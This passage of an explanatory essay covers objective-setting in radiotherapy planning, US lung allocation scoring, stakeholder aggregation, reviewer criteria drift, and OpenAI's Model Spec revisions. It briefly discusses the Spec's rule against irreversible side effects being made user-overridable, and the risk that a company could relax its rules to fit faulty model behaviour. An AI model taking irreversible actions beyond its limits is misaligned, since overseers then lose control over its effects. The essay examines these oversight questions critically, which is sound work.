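| Prostate, planning physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The physicians had made different trade-offs. In the prostate cases, for example, they protected the rectum and bladder better and accepted lower coverage of the safety margin around the target. But when they didn't know who had made each plan, they more often picked the dosimetrist's. This suggests that a single choice by a physician is a noisy measure of what that physician wants. It doesn't show that dosimetrists choose better, because the numbers are small and the differences not statistically significant. Howard and colleagues cite a similar finding from another department, where oncologists agreed with each other no better than with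 medical physicists, and individual reviewers were inconsistent too.

All the plans in Müller and colleagues' study were clinically acceptable, which makes a wrong choice less serious. The physicians took 13 minutes per prostate case at first and 7 minutes later, about as long as they had previously spent instructing planners and reviewing plans. For brain tumors, Müller and colleagues estimated a time saving of about 30%, but they got the times for the old process from interviews with staff.

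Some clinics object to navigation because they want similar patients to get similar plans. They would rather fix the weights or the ranking once and apply them to everyone. Supporters reply that patients differ in anatomy and medical history, so the physician should decide each case. Craft thinks either approach can be appropriate, depending on the type of cancer. He also points out that physicians in the United States traditionally approved a plan only at the end. If planners move the sliders without the physician, they may stop at a plan that meets the written goals even though the physician would have preferred one from another part of the front.

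### Learning from plans that clinicians approved

Hospitals have archives of approved plans, which contain information about what clinicians want. Inverse optimization recovers the weights by finding those under which an approved plan would have been optimal. In the example, plan 1 misses its goals by 2, 8 and 8 Gy, and only weights in the ratio 4:1:1 produce that result. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) applies this method to prostate treatments and notes that it needs only the dose distribution, not the original beam intensities. A statistical model can then learn to predict weights for new patients from their anatomy.

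Real plans are seldom exactly optimal under any weights, so the software looks for the weights that fit most closely. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) compares several ways of fitting weights to past prostate plans. Weights that preserved the clinicians' trade-offs produced the new plans most clinically similar to the old ones.

Knowledge-based planning predicts doses instead of weights. It uses a library of past plans to estimate the dose-volume curve that each organ could have in a new patient. The commercial version that Howard and colleagues describe then sets its objectives at the lower edge of the predicted range, so it aims for a result that is good compared with the past plans. A planner can use the prediction to tell whether a disappointing dose is due to the anatomy or to the settings. Physics World reports on an automated planning process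 that took 20 minutes in total, with less than five minutes of active work on average. In 18 of 20 cases, most reviewers preferred the automated plan or had no preference. The automated plans spared more of the rectum, while the manual plans had a lower maximum dose to the bladder.

Both methods reproduce the habits of the people who made the archive. An approved plan shows what somebody accepted, which may differ from what they wanted. Inverse optimization would infer from plan 3 that the rectum counts twice as much as the bladder, although the physician never considered the bladder. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) criticizes earlier methods for learning only from accepted plans, regardless of whether these met clinical guidelines. Similarly, if planners regularly stopped early, the library used in knowledge-based planning records the dose they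 reached as the best achievable.

Wheeler and colleagues add that training typically takes about 100 past plans, which a clinic won't have for a new technique. *Validation of knowledge-based and multicriterial optimization assistive auto-planning algorithms for prostate VMAT*, published in November 2025, found that automated versions of knowledge-based planning and MCO both produced acceptable plans in more than two-thirds of cases. It recommends MCO for patients with atypical anatomy, because a trained model is limited by the range of patients in its training data. MCO depends less on old plans, but somebody still has to choose its objectives and limits, and may well copy them from past practice.

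### Automated planning and language models

Automation removes the person who sets the weights or moves the sliders for each patient. In *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation*, an early prospective study of 20 patients with head and neck cancer, clinicians selected the automatically generated plan in 97% of cases. Later results have been more mixed. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiation Therapy Planning* followed 61 patients with brain tumors, including children. Reviewers judged 94% of the machine-learning plans and 93% of the manual plans acceptable. They selected a machine-learning plan for 36.1% of patients, close to the 34.5% expected from random choice, given the share of such plans on offer. The machine-learning plans took 46 minutes less to create.

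How well automated planning works depends heavily on how people set it up. In *Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality*, two oncologists ranked three plans for each of 20 patients without knowing their origin. One plan was manual, and two came from different versions of the same automated planner. The oncologists ranked the second version's plan best in 80% and 70% of cases, and the manual plan best in 5% and 15%. Both ranked the first version's plan best in only 15% of cases, little better than manual planning.

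Wheeler and colleagues used sliders to set up their planner. An operator adjusts them for one calibration patient, and the software stores the matching weights and applies them to new patients. To test whether a choice carries over, they compared two slider positions. Switching between them changed the mean rectum dose by 7.4 Gy in the calibration patient and by an average of 8.7 Gy in nine others. They then set up the planner for two hospitals, using 10 patients from each, and ran it on 20 new patients from each. In 31 of the 40 new cases, the hospitals' own staff preferred the automated plan to the original in a blind review. A team of one oncologist and one dosimetrist reviewed the plans at each hospital, so the result reflects the preferences of only four people, though the planner was meant to match their hospitals' preferences.

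By 2026, several community clinics were routinely using automated MCO. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* reports that its plans for prostate cancer were no worse than manual ones and usually needed only minor adjustments by dosimetrists.

Language models can also do the planner's part of the loop. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025), a model reads the current doses from the planning software, adjusts the objectives and runs the optimizer again. It doesn't learn from past plans, but its prompt includes guidance on when there is room for improvement and when an organ is getting more protection than it needs. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) reviews another experiment, in which models received a description of how physicists reason and five worked cases. Two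 of the models took an average of 16.3 and 9.8 minutes to complete a plan for cervical cancer. The review calls this evidence preliminary, and speed alone doesn't show that an oncologist would choose the plan.

*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (October 2026) describes a system that uses past plans as references. When a user asks for a general improvement, the model compares the current objectives and doses with those of a reference plan and recommends changes. The user can also order a specific change. These systems speed up the old loop, but they still adjust the objective, and the physician still reacts to one plan at a time.

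### When choosing can replace revising

Choosing a solution works better than revising the objective when software can compute the alternatives in advance, the right trade-off differs from case to case, and a qualified person already reviews every case. Radiotherapy often meets all three conditions. The physician can see the planned dose before treatment, and nobody needs to know which weights would have produced it. The extra effort may not be worthwhile for routine cases. Howard and colleagues needed about 40 minutes per patient to generate and navigate the plans, and they suggest reserving the method for complex cases.

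Choosing among plans fails when the reviewer's complaint is about something no slider controls. Craft's example is a hot spot, a small region that gets too much dose. Planners can spend hours trying to reduce the dose there without making the rest of the plan worse, because software with one or two objectives per organ can't show how removing the hot spot would affect the rest of the plan. Someone then has to revise the objective by adding a term for that region. Craft also considers making every voxel its own objective, but this would mean about a million objectives and require a very different kind of software.

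A collision avoidance system can't offer pilots a choice. ACAS X picks an instruction every second, which leaves a pilot no time to weigh collision risk against needless alerts. Experts can choose among complete versions of the system, as they did for Lepird, but that choice then governs millions of encounters that none of them will inspect. Wheeler and colleagues' planner similarly applies a stored objective to each new patient. They recommend moving the sliders for unusual patients too and averaging the weights, so that the objective works for more kinds of anatomy. A physician can still reject a plan if the objective suits the patient badly, whereas the developers of a collision avoidance system have to find such cases before it enters service.

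## Settling one objective when stakeholders disagree

A physician can choose a radiotherapy plan with a different trade-off for each patient, but a donated lung that goes to one candidate can't go to another. A country therefore needs one rule for ranking everyone who is waiting, and the people affected want different things from it. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes that rule, and the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees it. Since March 2023, the rule has been a weighted sum. The optimizer only sorts candidates by their totals, so nearly all the difficulty is in setting the objective.

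### The composite allocation score

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) sets out the new score for the OPTN's board. The old rule sorted candidates into 36 classes and ranked people only within a class. A far sicker candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor could not rank above one at 249 miles. Continuous distribution drops the classes and ranks everyone by a weighted sum of nine ratings. Each rating runs from 0 to 1, so its weight is the most points a candidate can get for that attribute. The weights add up to 100.

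| Goal | What counts | Points at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Biological disadvantage | Blood type, antibodies against donor tissue, height | 5 each |
| Patient access | Being under 18 | 20 |
| Patient access | Having once donated an organ | 5 |
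| Placement efficiency | Travel cost and other effects of distance | 5 each |

A rating scale decides how many of the available points a candidate receives, and its shape can matter as much as the weight. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) prints the formulas. For a candidate expected to survive d days of the next 365, the urgency points at launch were

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

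A drop in expected survival without a transplant from 30 days to 20 gives a candidate 1.8 more points, while a drop from 350 to 340 gives 0.1 more. The OPTN's lung committee wanted the points to follow this curve because losing a day takes away a larger share of the candidate's remaining chance of getting an organ when few days are left. The committee counted each day of expected survival after the transplant equally, so the points for those days rise in a straight line.

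### How the committee chose the weights

Analysts first worked out which weights would best reproduce the old rankings, much as inverse optimization recovers weights from approved radiotherapy plans. For adult donors, the weights were 81% for distance, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age. Nobody had chosen these percentages, which resulted from sorting candidates by distance first.

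The committee then asked people what they wanted, using the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty described in a 1980 book. Participants compare the criteria themselves in pairs and say how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose somebody says that urgency is twice as important as long-term survival, long-term survival twice as important as distance, and urgency six times as important as distance. The answers are slightly inconsistent, because twice times twice is four. The method finds the weights that fit best. With three criteria, these are proportional to the geometric mean of each criterion's ratios:

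- urgency: the cube root of 1 × 2 × 6, or 2.29
- long-term survival: the cube root of ½ × 1 × 2, or 1
- distance: the cube root of ⅙ × ½ × 1, or 0.44

Dividing by the total gives weights of 61%, 27% and 12%. For a group, organizers can average the members' weights or combine their ratios before calculating the weights.

The 196 participants included patients, transplant professionals and interested members of the public. They wanted about a quarter of the score to go to urgency, a quarter to post-transplant outcomes, 20% to children, 12% to previous donors and 10% to placement efficiency. That leaves 8% for biological disadvantage, but Miller and Alcorn say elsewhere that participants gave it about 40%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Staff of the organizations that recover organs ranked efficiency higher than the other participants did, so a different mix of volunteers would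 have produced different averages.

The exercise was easy to join, but it asked about criteria in the abstract, whereas the experts who compared versions of ACAS X were looking at results. A person who says that blood type deserves 5% has not seen who would receive a lung under that weight. The committee got that information from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which simulated four sets of weights and then six more. The table shows three of the last six.

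| Simulated result | Old rule | Urgency and outcomes equal, efficiency 10% | Equal, efficiency 20% | Urgency double, efficiency 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 280 | 231 |
| Recipients who died within two years | 23.38% | 23.44% | 24.08% | 23.71% |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 236 | 345 |
| Lungs expected to fly | 81% | 79% | 69% | 78% |

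The committee chose the version with equal weights and 10% for efficiency, citing a chart in which it had the best combined survival before and after transplant. The table supports this choice less strongly. Doubling the weight on urgency avoids another 29 deaths on the list, and it would take more than 10,000 transplants, several years' supply, for a difference of 0.27 percentage points in later mortality to cancel that out. But participants had asked for equal weights, and the committee also wanted to make good use of each organ.

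The committee required that children have at least as much access to transplants as before, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for the weight that would ensure it. Raising the weight above 20% hardly changed children's transplant rates. The committee overruled the participants on previous donors, cutting the weight for that attribute from 12% to 5%, because such candidates are extremely rare and the points would have come from other attributes.

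The weights did not change after public comment in August and September 2021. Some commenters wanted less weight on post-transplant survival because it is hard to predict. The committee replied that the five-year prediction was nearly as good as the one-year prediction already in use, with C-statistics of 59.3% and 60.6% respectively. A C-statistic is the chance that a model correctly orders two patients by risk, and guessing scores 50%. The reply did not address the complaint that a quarter of the score depends on a weak prediction.

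### Type O candidates and the 2023 correction

People with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs are compatible with everyone. The old rule protected type O candidates by offering lungs first to candidates with the donor's blood type, then to others who were compatible. The new rule replaced that priority with points.

All three biological attributes used the same curve, 5 × (100^p − 1) / 99, where p is the share of donors a candidate can't accept. The curve is steep, to favor candidates who can accept very few donors. A candidate who can accept half of all donors, as is roughly true for type O, gets 0.45 of the 5 points. The committee had chosen 5% partly because blood type made up about 5% of the old rule, but on this scale blood type could make a difference of at most about half a point out of 100.

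The simulations should have shown this problem, but they predicted more transplants for type O candidates (OPTN, 2024). In the first three months after the launch on March 9, 2023, the group's share fell. According to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, it emerged in July that the modeling had not screened out incompatible blood types. Simulated type O candidates could therefore presumably receive lungs that real ones could not use.

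Lung transplants rose overall under the new policy, and that total alone would have hidden a drop for type O recipients. *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* (OPTN, 2023) reports 1,543 lung-alone transplants in the policy's first six months, up 11.2% from 1,387 in the six months before. Over the same period, transplants for type O recipients fell from 646 to 601. If both counts cover the same kinds of transplant, the type O share dropped from about 47% to 39%, while transplants for everyone else rose by 27%.

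The board approved a correction on September 22, 2023, and it took effect five days later. The correction kept the weight at 5% but changed the scale, giving type O candidates all 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The OPTN said that routine monitoring had detected the problem (Medical Xpress, 2024). That description seems fair, and the response was quick, but the monitoring could detect the problem only because somebody had decided to break the results down by blood type.

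In the three months after the correction, lung-alone transplants for type O candidates rose by 11.6%, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, and waiting-list mortality did not rise for any blood type. The one-year report by OPTN (2024) compares the first year of the new rule, about half of it before the correction, with the year before:

| Per 100 patient-years | Before | After |
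|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 281 | 327 |
| Deaths, or removals from the list for being too sick | 24 | 17 |

These are before-and-after comparisons, so a larger supply of donated lungs could explain part of the improvement. The type O problem also persisted after the correction. In October 2025 the committee was again working on ways to improve these candidates' access (OPTN, 2025), and *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) finds that they still face disparities despite the overall gains.

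### The 2025 dispute over distance

HRSA complained instead that organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, were increasingly skipping down the ranked list. HRSA found that the skipping had risen along with the new lung rule, and about 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. One committee member said a long list tempts people to skip because hospitals have an hour to answer the first offers and then 30 minutes for each further candidate, so getting through the top 20 can take at least 11 hours.

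The board told the committee to deal with this before any further change for type O. The committee looked at three ways of favoring nearby hospitals, and OPTN's (2025) summary of the November 17 meeting gives their simulated effects. The option that was mildest for children raised the efficiency weight to 15% and used a steeper distance scale. It cut median travel by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of transplant programs among the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. Short candidates, who are mostly women and already have trouble getting lungs, did slightly worse.

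Twelve members voted to change nothing while monitoring continued. Out-of-sequence placements were already falling, and the committee did not know whether distance was causing them. The vice chair then asked which of the three options the members would choose if they had to. Nine picked the 15% option and three abstained. On November 20 the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN's meeting summary (2025).

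The change made the distance scale far steeper, though every other weight shrank by only about 6%, with urgency going from 25 points to 23.61 and the type O bonus from 5 to 4.72. By the policy's own formulas, a candidate whose hospital is 400 nautical miles from the donor used to lead one at 1,000 miles by 1.3 points and now leads by 9. If the nearer candidate is expected to survive 180 days, an otherwise identical candidate at 1,000 miles used to move ahead with an expected survival of less than about 156 days. That threshold is now about 64 days. As with the blood-type points, anyone who followed only the weights would have missed this.

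HRSA's case deserves weight, because a carefully balanced score achieves little if people don't follow it, and patients whom an organization skips lose their place without any public decision. Its choice of procedure is harder to defend. The emergency measure took effect in May 2026, nearly six months after the vote, and formal public comment began only that month. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation criticized both the evidence and the use of the emergency route. Nearly 350 people used the foundation's template to object, so many of the comments under OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* share the same paragraphs. They are better evidence of how many people object than of what trade-off those people would accept. The measure expires after twelve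 months unless the board makes it permanent.

Continuous distribution has not reached other organs. The kidney and pancreas committees published a concept paper in 2021 and a request for feedback in 2022, and OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes their work on attributes, rating scales and a first simulation request. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* then announced that HRSA had told the OPTN to stop all new work on continuous distribution and deal with out-of-sequence placement first. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, ending the pause depends on fixing that problem. In November 2025 the board was discussing what the lung change might mean for restarting the work.

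### Averages, votes, guarantees and a single decider

The lung rule passed through several ways of settling a disagreement, and they can lead to different answers. Suppose three groups have to choose among five allocation rules. Simulations give each rule a score from 0 to 100 for helping urgent patients, for long-term survival and for keeping lungs close to the donor. Patients put 60% of the weight on urgency, surgeons 60% on survival and recovery organizations 60% on nearness. Each group splits the remaining 40% equally between the other two goals. (All the numbers are invented.)

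| Rule | Urgency, survival, nearness | Patients' total | Surgeons' total | Recovery organizations' total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 90, 40, 30 | **68** | 48 | 44 | 53.3 |
| Survival | 40, 90, 30 | 48 | **68** | 44 | 53.3 |
| Local | 30, 30, 95 | 43 | 43 | **69** | 51.7 |
| National | 80, 80, 5 | 65 | 65 | 35 | 55.0 |
| Balanced | 65, 65, 60 | 64 | 64 | 62 | **63.3** |

Averaging the groups' weights selects Balanced, which no group ranks first and two groups rank third. That isn't a defect in itself, because Balanced scores close to each group's favorite, and averaging can never select a rule that every group likes less than some other rule on the list. But averaging lets groups gain by exaggerating. If patients claim to care only about urgency and surgeons only about survival, the averaged weights become 40%, 40% and 20%. National, which both groups prefer to Balanced,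 then wins by 65 to 64.

Voting on the results avoids asking for weights, but it ignores how much each group would lose. National beats Balanced by two votes to one, although the winners gain only one point each and the recovery organizations lose 27. The votes also form a cycle, because Urgent beats National and Balanced beats Urgent, each by two to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. In the lung committee, "no change" won when it was on the list, but the board adopted the option that won after the vice chair removed "no change".

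A minimum guarantee protects the group that would lose most. If every group must get at least 50 points, only Balanced qualifies. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) applies this idea to regions that share their organs. Pooling wastes fewer organs, so in principle every region can gain. But a policy that treats all patients equally wherever they live may take so many organs from a region with many donors that the region would do better alone. Okada's method adjusts patients' priorities to find an efficient policy that leaves each region at least as well off as it would be alone, within a small tolerance. Stakeholders must still decide how high to set the guarantee, since no option in the table meets a minimum of 65 and every option meets a minimum of 35.

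Somebody has to make that decision, and to choose an objective when majority votes form a cycle or the groups refuse to compromise. Giving one body the final say settles the matter and makes clear who is responsible. It also allows that body to overrule the people who know most about the subject, as the OPTN's board did. A sensible order is to set the guarantees first, use averaged weights to find candidate objectives that meet them, and show each group the simulated results before the responsible body chooses. The lung committee came close to following this order in 2021.

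### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of "collective alignment", a public consultation on its language models. The objective was the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world read prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked several possible responses and explained their rankings. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses by how well they followed the Spec, then compared the two sets of rankings.

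They mostly agreed, and where disagreements recurred, OpenAI's researchers turned them into proposed changes to the Spec. The company adopted some of these. It did not adopt proposals to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, citing the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. It also deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults, saying this needed more research and product work first.

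Unlike the lung respondents, participants judged results, and their explanations could reveal concerns that the Spec left out. But where people disagreed with the model's ranking, the model may only have misapplied the Spec. A thousand volunteers are also a small sample for products with users in most countries, and the majority's preference is little evidence of whether a response would harm a minority. OpenAI used the rankings to find passages worth reconsidering and made the decisions itself, rather than counting the rankings as votes.

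### What the organizers decide beforehand

Critics object that such consultations lend legitimacy to choices the organizers have already made. OpenAI selected the prompts and the responses that people could rank, and decided which disagreements to act on. The OPTN listed the attributes before asking anyone to compare them, and its board had committed to continuous distribution in 2018. Participants in the pairwise exercise did not set the curve that left type O candidates with half a point, and they could have favored blood type in every comparison without learning that the curve existed.

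The objection is right about how much the organizers controlled, but that doesn't mean the participants changed nothing. Participants in the lung exercise commented that one year was too short to judge a transplant, and the committee moved to five. Distance fell from 81% of the score to the 10% that participants had asked for. Publication also let anyone check the formulas and the counts for each blood type, and in 2026 it let patients cite the committee's vote when they objected to the board's decision.

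Whether a consultation has any effect depends on what participants can change. Organizers can let them propose attributes and options, show them results for each affected group, and give written reasons for rejecting a proposal. The discussion should also cover the rating scales, because in lung allocation they determined who moved up the transplant list at least as much as the weights did.

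## Telling a better specification from a drifting one

Reviewers in a loop judge results repeatedly, whereas a consultation usually records people's views once. By the fifth round, reviewers may be applying a different standard from the one they started with. They may have learned what they want, or seen a fault so often that it no longer bothers them. The revised objective can look the same in either case, so a team needs other evidence to tell which has happened.

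A change of this kind in reviewers' standards is called criteria drift. In specification drift, the objective itself moves away from its stated purpose over many rounds, without anyone deciding that it should. Criteria drift can lead to this, but so can a long series of small fixes, even if nobody's standards have changed.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine people grade a language model's output. All nine had experience building software on such models. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade outputs as good or bad, and selects automated checks that agree with the grades. They had up to 40 minutes and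 thought aloud.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any output that listed a name that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

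The instructions also told the model not to extract hashtags. Some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and one participant realized that the criterion didn't settle whether "Nike" was acceptable if it came from a hashtag. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two other participants reached opposite answers.

Grading some outputs before choosing criteria did not prevent the drift. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have prevented it either, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep unsettling the standard. The study did not test this, since nobody used the tool for longer than 40 minutes. Most participants were also judging a task that the researchers had set, and people may have firmer standards for their own work. The study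 is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it doesn't show how common it is in other groups, such as pilots judging alerts.

It also leaves open whether the new criteria were better. Asking for "most" may be more sensible than asking for "all", or the two participants may have given up on a reasonable demand because the model kept failing to meet it. One way to find out would be to show them outputs from a model that lists only proper nouns and see whether they want the strict criterion back.

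### Measuring the change against something fixed

Measuring how far a standard has moved requires reviewers to judge the same thing twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Software had generated six of the ideas. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same both times, but nobody had told the participants that an idea would be repeated.

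Individual ratings of the repeated idea were not very stable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change was more than noise. The average rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that reviewers are inconsistent than that they drift in one direction. Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of inconsistency but does not correct a shift that all the reviewers share.

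After the first occasion, Zhang and colleagues fitted a program to the participants' ratings and let it select the second set of generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16, and they conclude that the improvement had been transient. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval around the corrected figure, −0.77 to 0.45, includes the whole original gain. If familiarity raises ratings, the correction also subtracts too much, because participants had seen the repeated idea before, while more than half of the generated ideas were new to them.

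Participants rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and the study found no significant change in how much each quality counted towards the overall score. If reviewers become more generous without changing these weights, side-by-side comparisons are safer than scores, because a reviewer who has become half a point more generous adds it to both results and still prefers the same one.

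Reviewing outputs does not always improve how people weight their criteria. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who evaluated language models' answers over three rounds and did not become better judges of them. They merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions and rewarded long answers with many references, even when the references were of doubtful relevance or credibility. They still disagreed after the researchers simplified the task.

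### Do reviewers build their preferences or discover them?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people's answers can be unstable because they often have no ready-made preference to report. They build one while answering, so the form of the question affects the answer.

In a 1988 experiment by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, people considered two road safety programs. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million. The other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. One group chose between them, and 67% took the safer program. Another group saw the same programs with one of the costs missing, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% gave an amount that implied a preference for the safer program.

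The safer program prevents 70 more casualties for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. A team that asked people to choose would conclude that most think this is worth paying, and a team that asked for amounts would conclude the opposite. Comparisons and direct weights can therefore produce different objectives from similar people, as well as requiring different amounts of effort from reviewers.

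Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had found a similar reversal with gambles in 1971. Participants chose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, and later set a price on each. In every pair where they had chosen the likely small win, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the large one.

The economist Charles Plott defended the opposing view in 1996. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a real stake to find out what they are. Experiments by James Cox and David Grether, published the same year, partly support him. Reversals appeared at first in their auctions for real money, but after five repetitions people's bids generally agreed with their choices.

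Bidders in an auction get quick feedback, but most reviewers do not. For example, a pilot who accepts a higher collision risk in exchange for fewer alerts will probably never experience the consequences. Practice in reviewing may therefore make people's answers more consistent without bringing them closer to anything they wanted beforehand. A team can partly test this by splitting its reviewers into two groups and showing them the same results in different orders. If the groups end up with similar weights, the order did not determine the answer. If they don't, the weights depend partly on the order, and more rounds with one of the groups won't correct that.

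Interactive multiobjective optimization, in which a person steers the search as it runs, lets that person change their mind. Kaisa Miettinen, Francisco Ruiz and Andrzej Wierzbicki described two phases in a 2008 introduction to these methods. In the learning phase, the person explores what is achievable and revises their preferences freely. In the decision phase, they look for the best solution within the region they have settled on. A physician does much the same when they first pull every slider to its limit to see what happens to the other organs, then make small adjustments around one plan.

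If an early answer contradicts a later one, Lepird's Bayesian method treats the difference as random variation and produces an estimate somewhere between the two, but the reviewer may have changed their answer because they learned something. It would be better for the software to leave exploratory answers out of the final estimate or ask the early questions again. Knowing when exploration has ended is difficult, because the reviewer can say so but may be wrong.

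### Four reasons an objective changes

Suppose in the second round pilots reject a version of the warning system with 20 reversed alerts, and in the eighth they approve one with 25. At least four explanations are possible, and each leaves different evidence.

| What happened | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers learned something | Replays showed that some reversals prevent collisions | In a blind regrading, the pilots now accept the old version too, and they can point to the reversals that help |
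| Requirements changed | The system must now handle aircraft that maneuver more | The change log contains a dated decision from outside the review |
| Reviewers grew used to a fault | Reversals no longer strike them as odd | New pilots object, even after hearing the reasons for accepting them |
| Small fixes accumulated | Each round added one reversal | The latest version does much worse than the first on fixed reference cases |

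For a blind regrading, the team mixes old results with new ones, removes the dates and version numbers, and asks the same reviewers to grade them again. If reviewers were as inconsistent as those in the Duke study, the team would need about 80 repeated ratings to measure an average shift to within half a point on a ten-point scale. Regrading can show that the standard has moved but not why, since pilots who have learned something and pilots who have stopped noticing problems would both accept the old version.

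New reviewers help separate those two explanations, but only if they get the same information as the experienced pilots. A newcomer who has never seen a reversal prevent a collision will object to all of them, just as the experienced pilots once did. The team should collect the newcomers' first reactions, show them the evidence that persuaded the experienced pilots, and ask again. If the newcomers still object, the experienced pilots have probably become too tolerant. The first reactions are still worth keeping, because people who use the system in service won't have seen that evidence either.

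Accumulated fixes are the easiest to miss because each one can pass review. If a team accepts any version that raises the collision rate by no more than 2% over the previous one, ten rounds can raise it by 22%. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline, as the ACAS X developers did with TCAS, reveals the total change. Fixed reference cases reveal it for particular situations, if the team keeps the original grades. When requirements change, the team should add new cases and keep the old ones so that it can see what the change made worse.

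A change log should record who asked for each change, which results prompted it, and what the team expected it to do. The team should write down that expectation before the next round, because people can justify almost any change afterwards. The log can't replace the fixed comparison, because it won't include changes that nobody noticed.

### Specifications that companies revise in public

OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI revised after its public consultation, is an objective written in words instead of numbers. OpenAI trains its models to follow it and tests whether they do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces another.

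| Date | Main changes | Reason or aim given |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | New top authority level; principles for agents that act in the world | Models doing more than chat; public feedback |
| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, and on users' ties to other people | Better support for well-being |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | Teenagers' developmental needs |
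| August 18, 2026 | More on teenagers and on false premises; advice for older models removed | Clarity; some advice was outdated |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values | More capable models taking more consequential actions |

Most of these reasons are changed requirements, such as new products and new groups of users. Dated versions let outsiders check the reasons against the text. The October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with three goals: to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and protect the company's license to operate. The same goals appear in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the following March, so the stated purpose had not changed in those five months. That article argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit.

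The October 2026 revision is a good test of that argument. It dropped most of the style rules and began calling the model GPT instead of "the assistant", according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice despite the reorganization. The absolute prohibitions had not changed, and the order of priority among instructions was fundamentally the same.

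One short edit to the Spec may matter more than much of the rewording. The principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, for example by avoiding irreversible ones, used to be root-level, so no user or developer could override it. It is now user-level, so a user can explicitly override it. The release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* mentions revised guidance on side effects but not the lower level. The changelog entry that Mowshowitz quotes records the new level but gives no reason for it. He adds that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, assessed the edit as making no practical difference, because users could already permit such actions. That may be right, but the edit would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had explained it.

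The revision also removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI classed this as deleting style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Even a complete log can mislead readers if the people who write it label a substantive change as a minor one.

When training produces behavior that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec is right if the behavior shows that the rule was a bad one, but a company that had grown used to a fault could also change the Spec to permit it. The Spec usually describes behavior that OpenAI expects to reach within about three months, which keeps it realistic but ties it closely to what current models do. It would help if the changelog marked every case in which OpenAI relaxed a rule to match its models.

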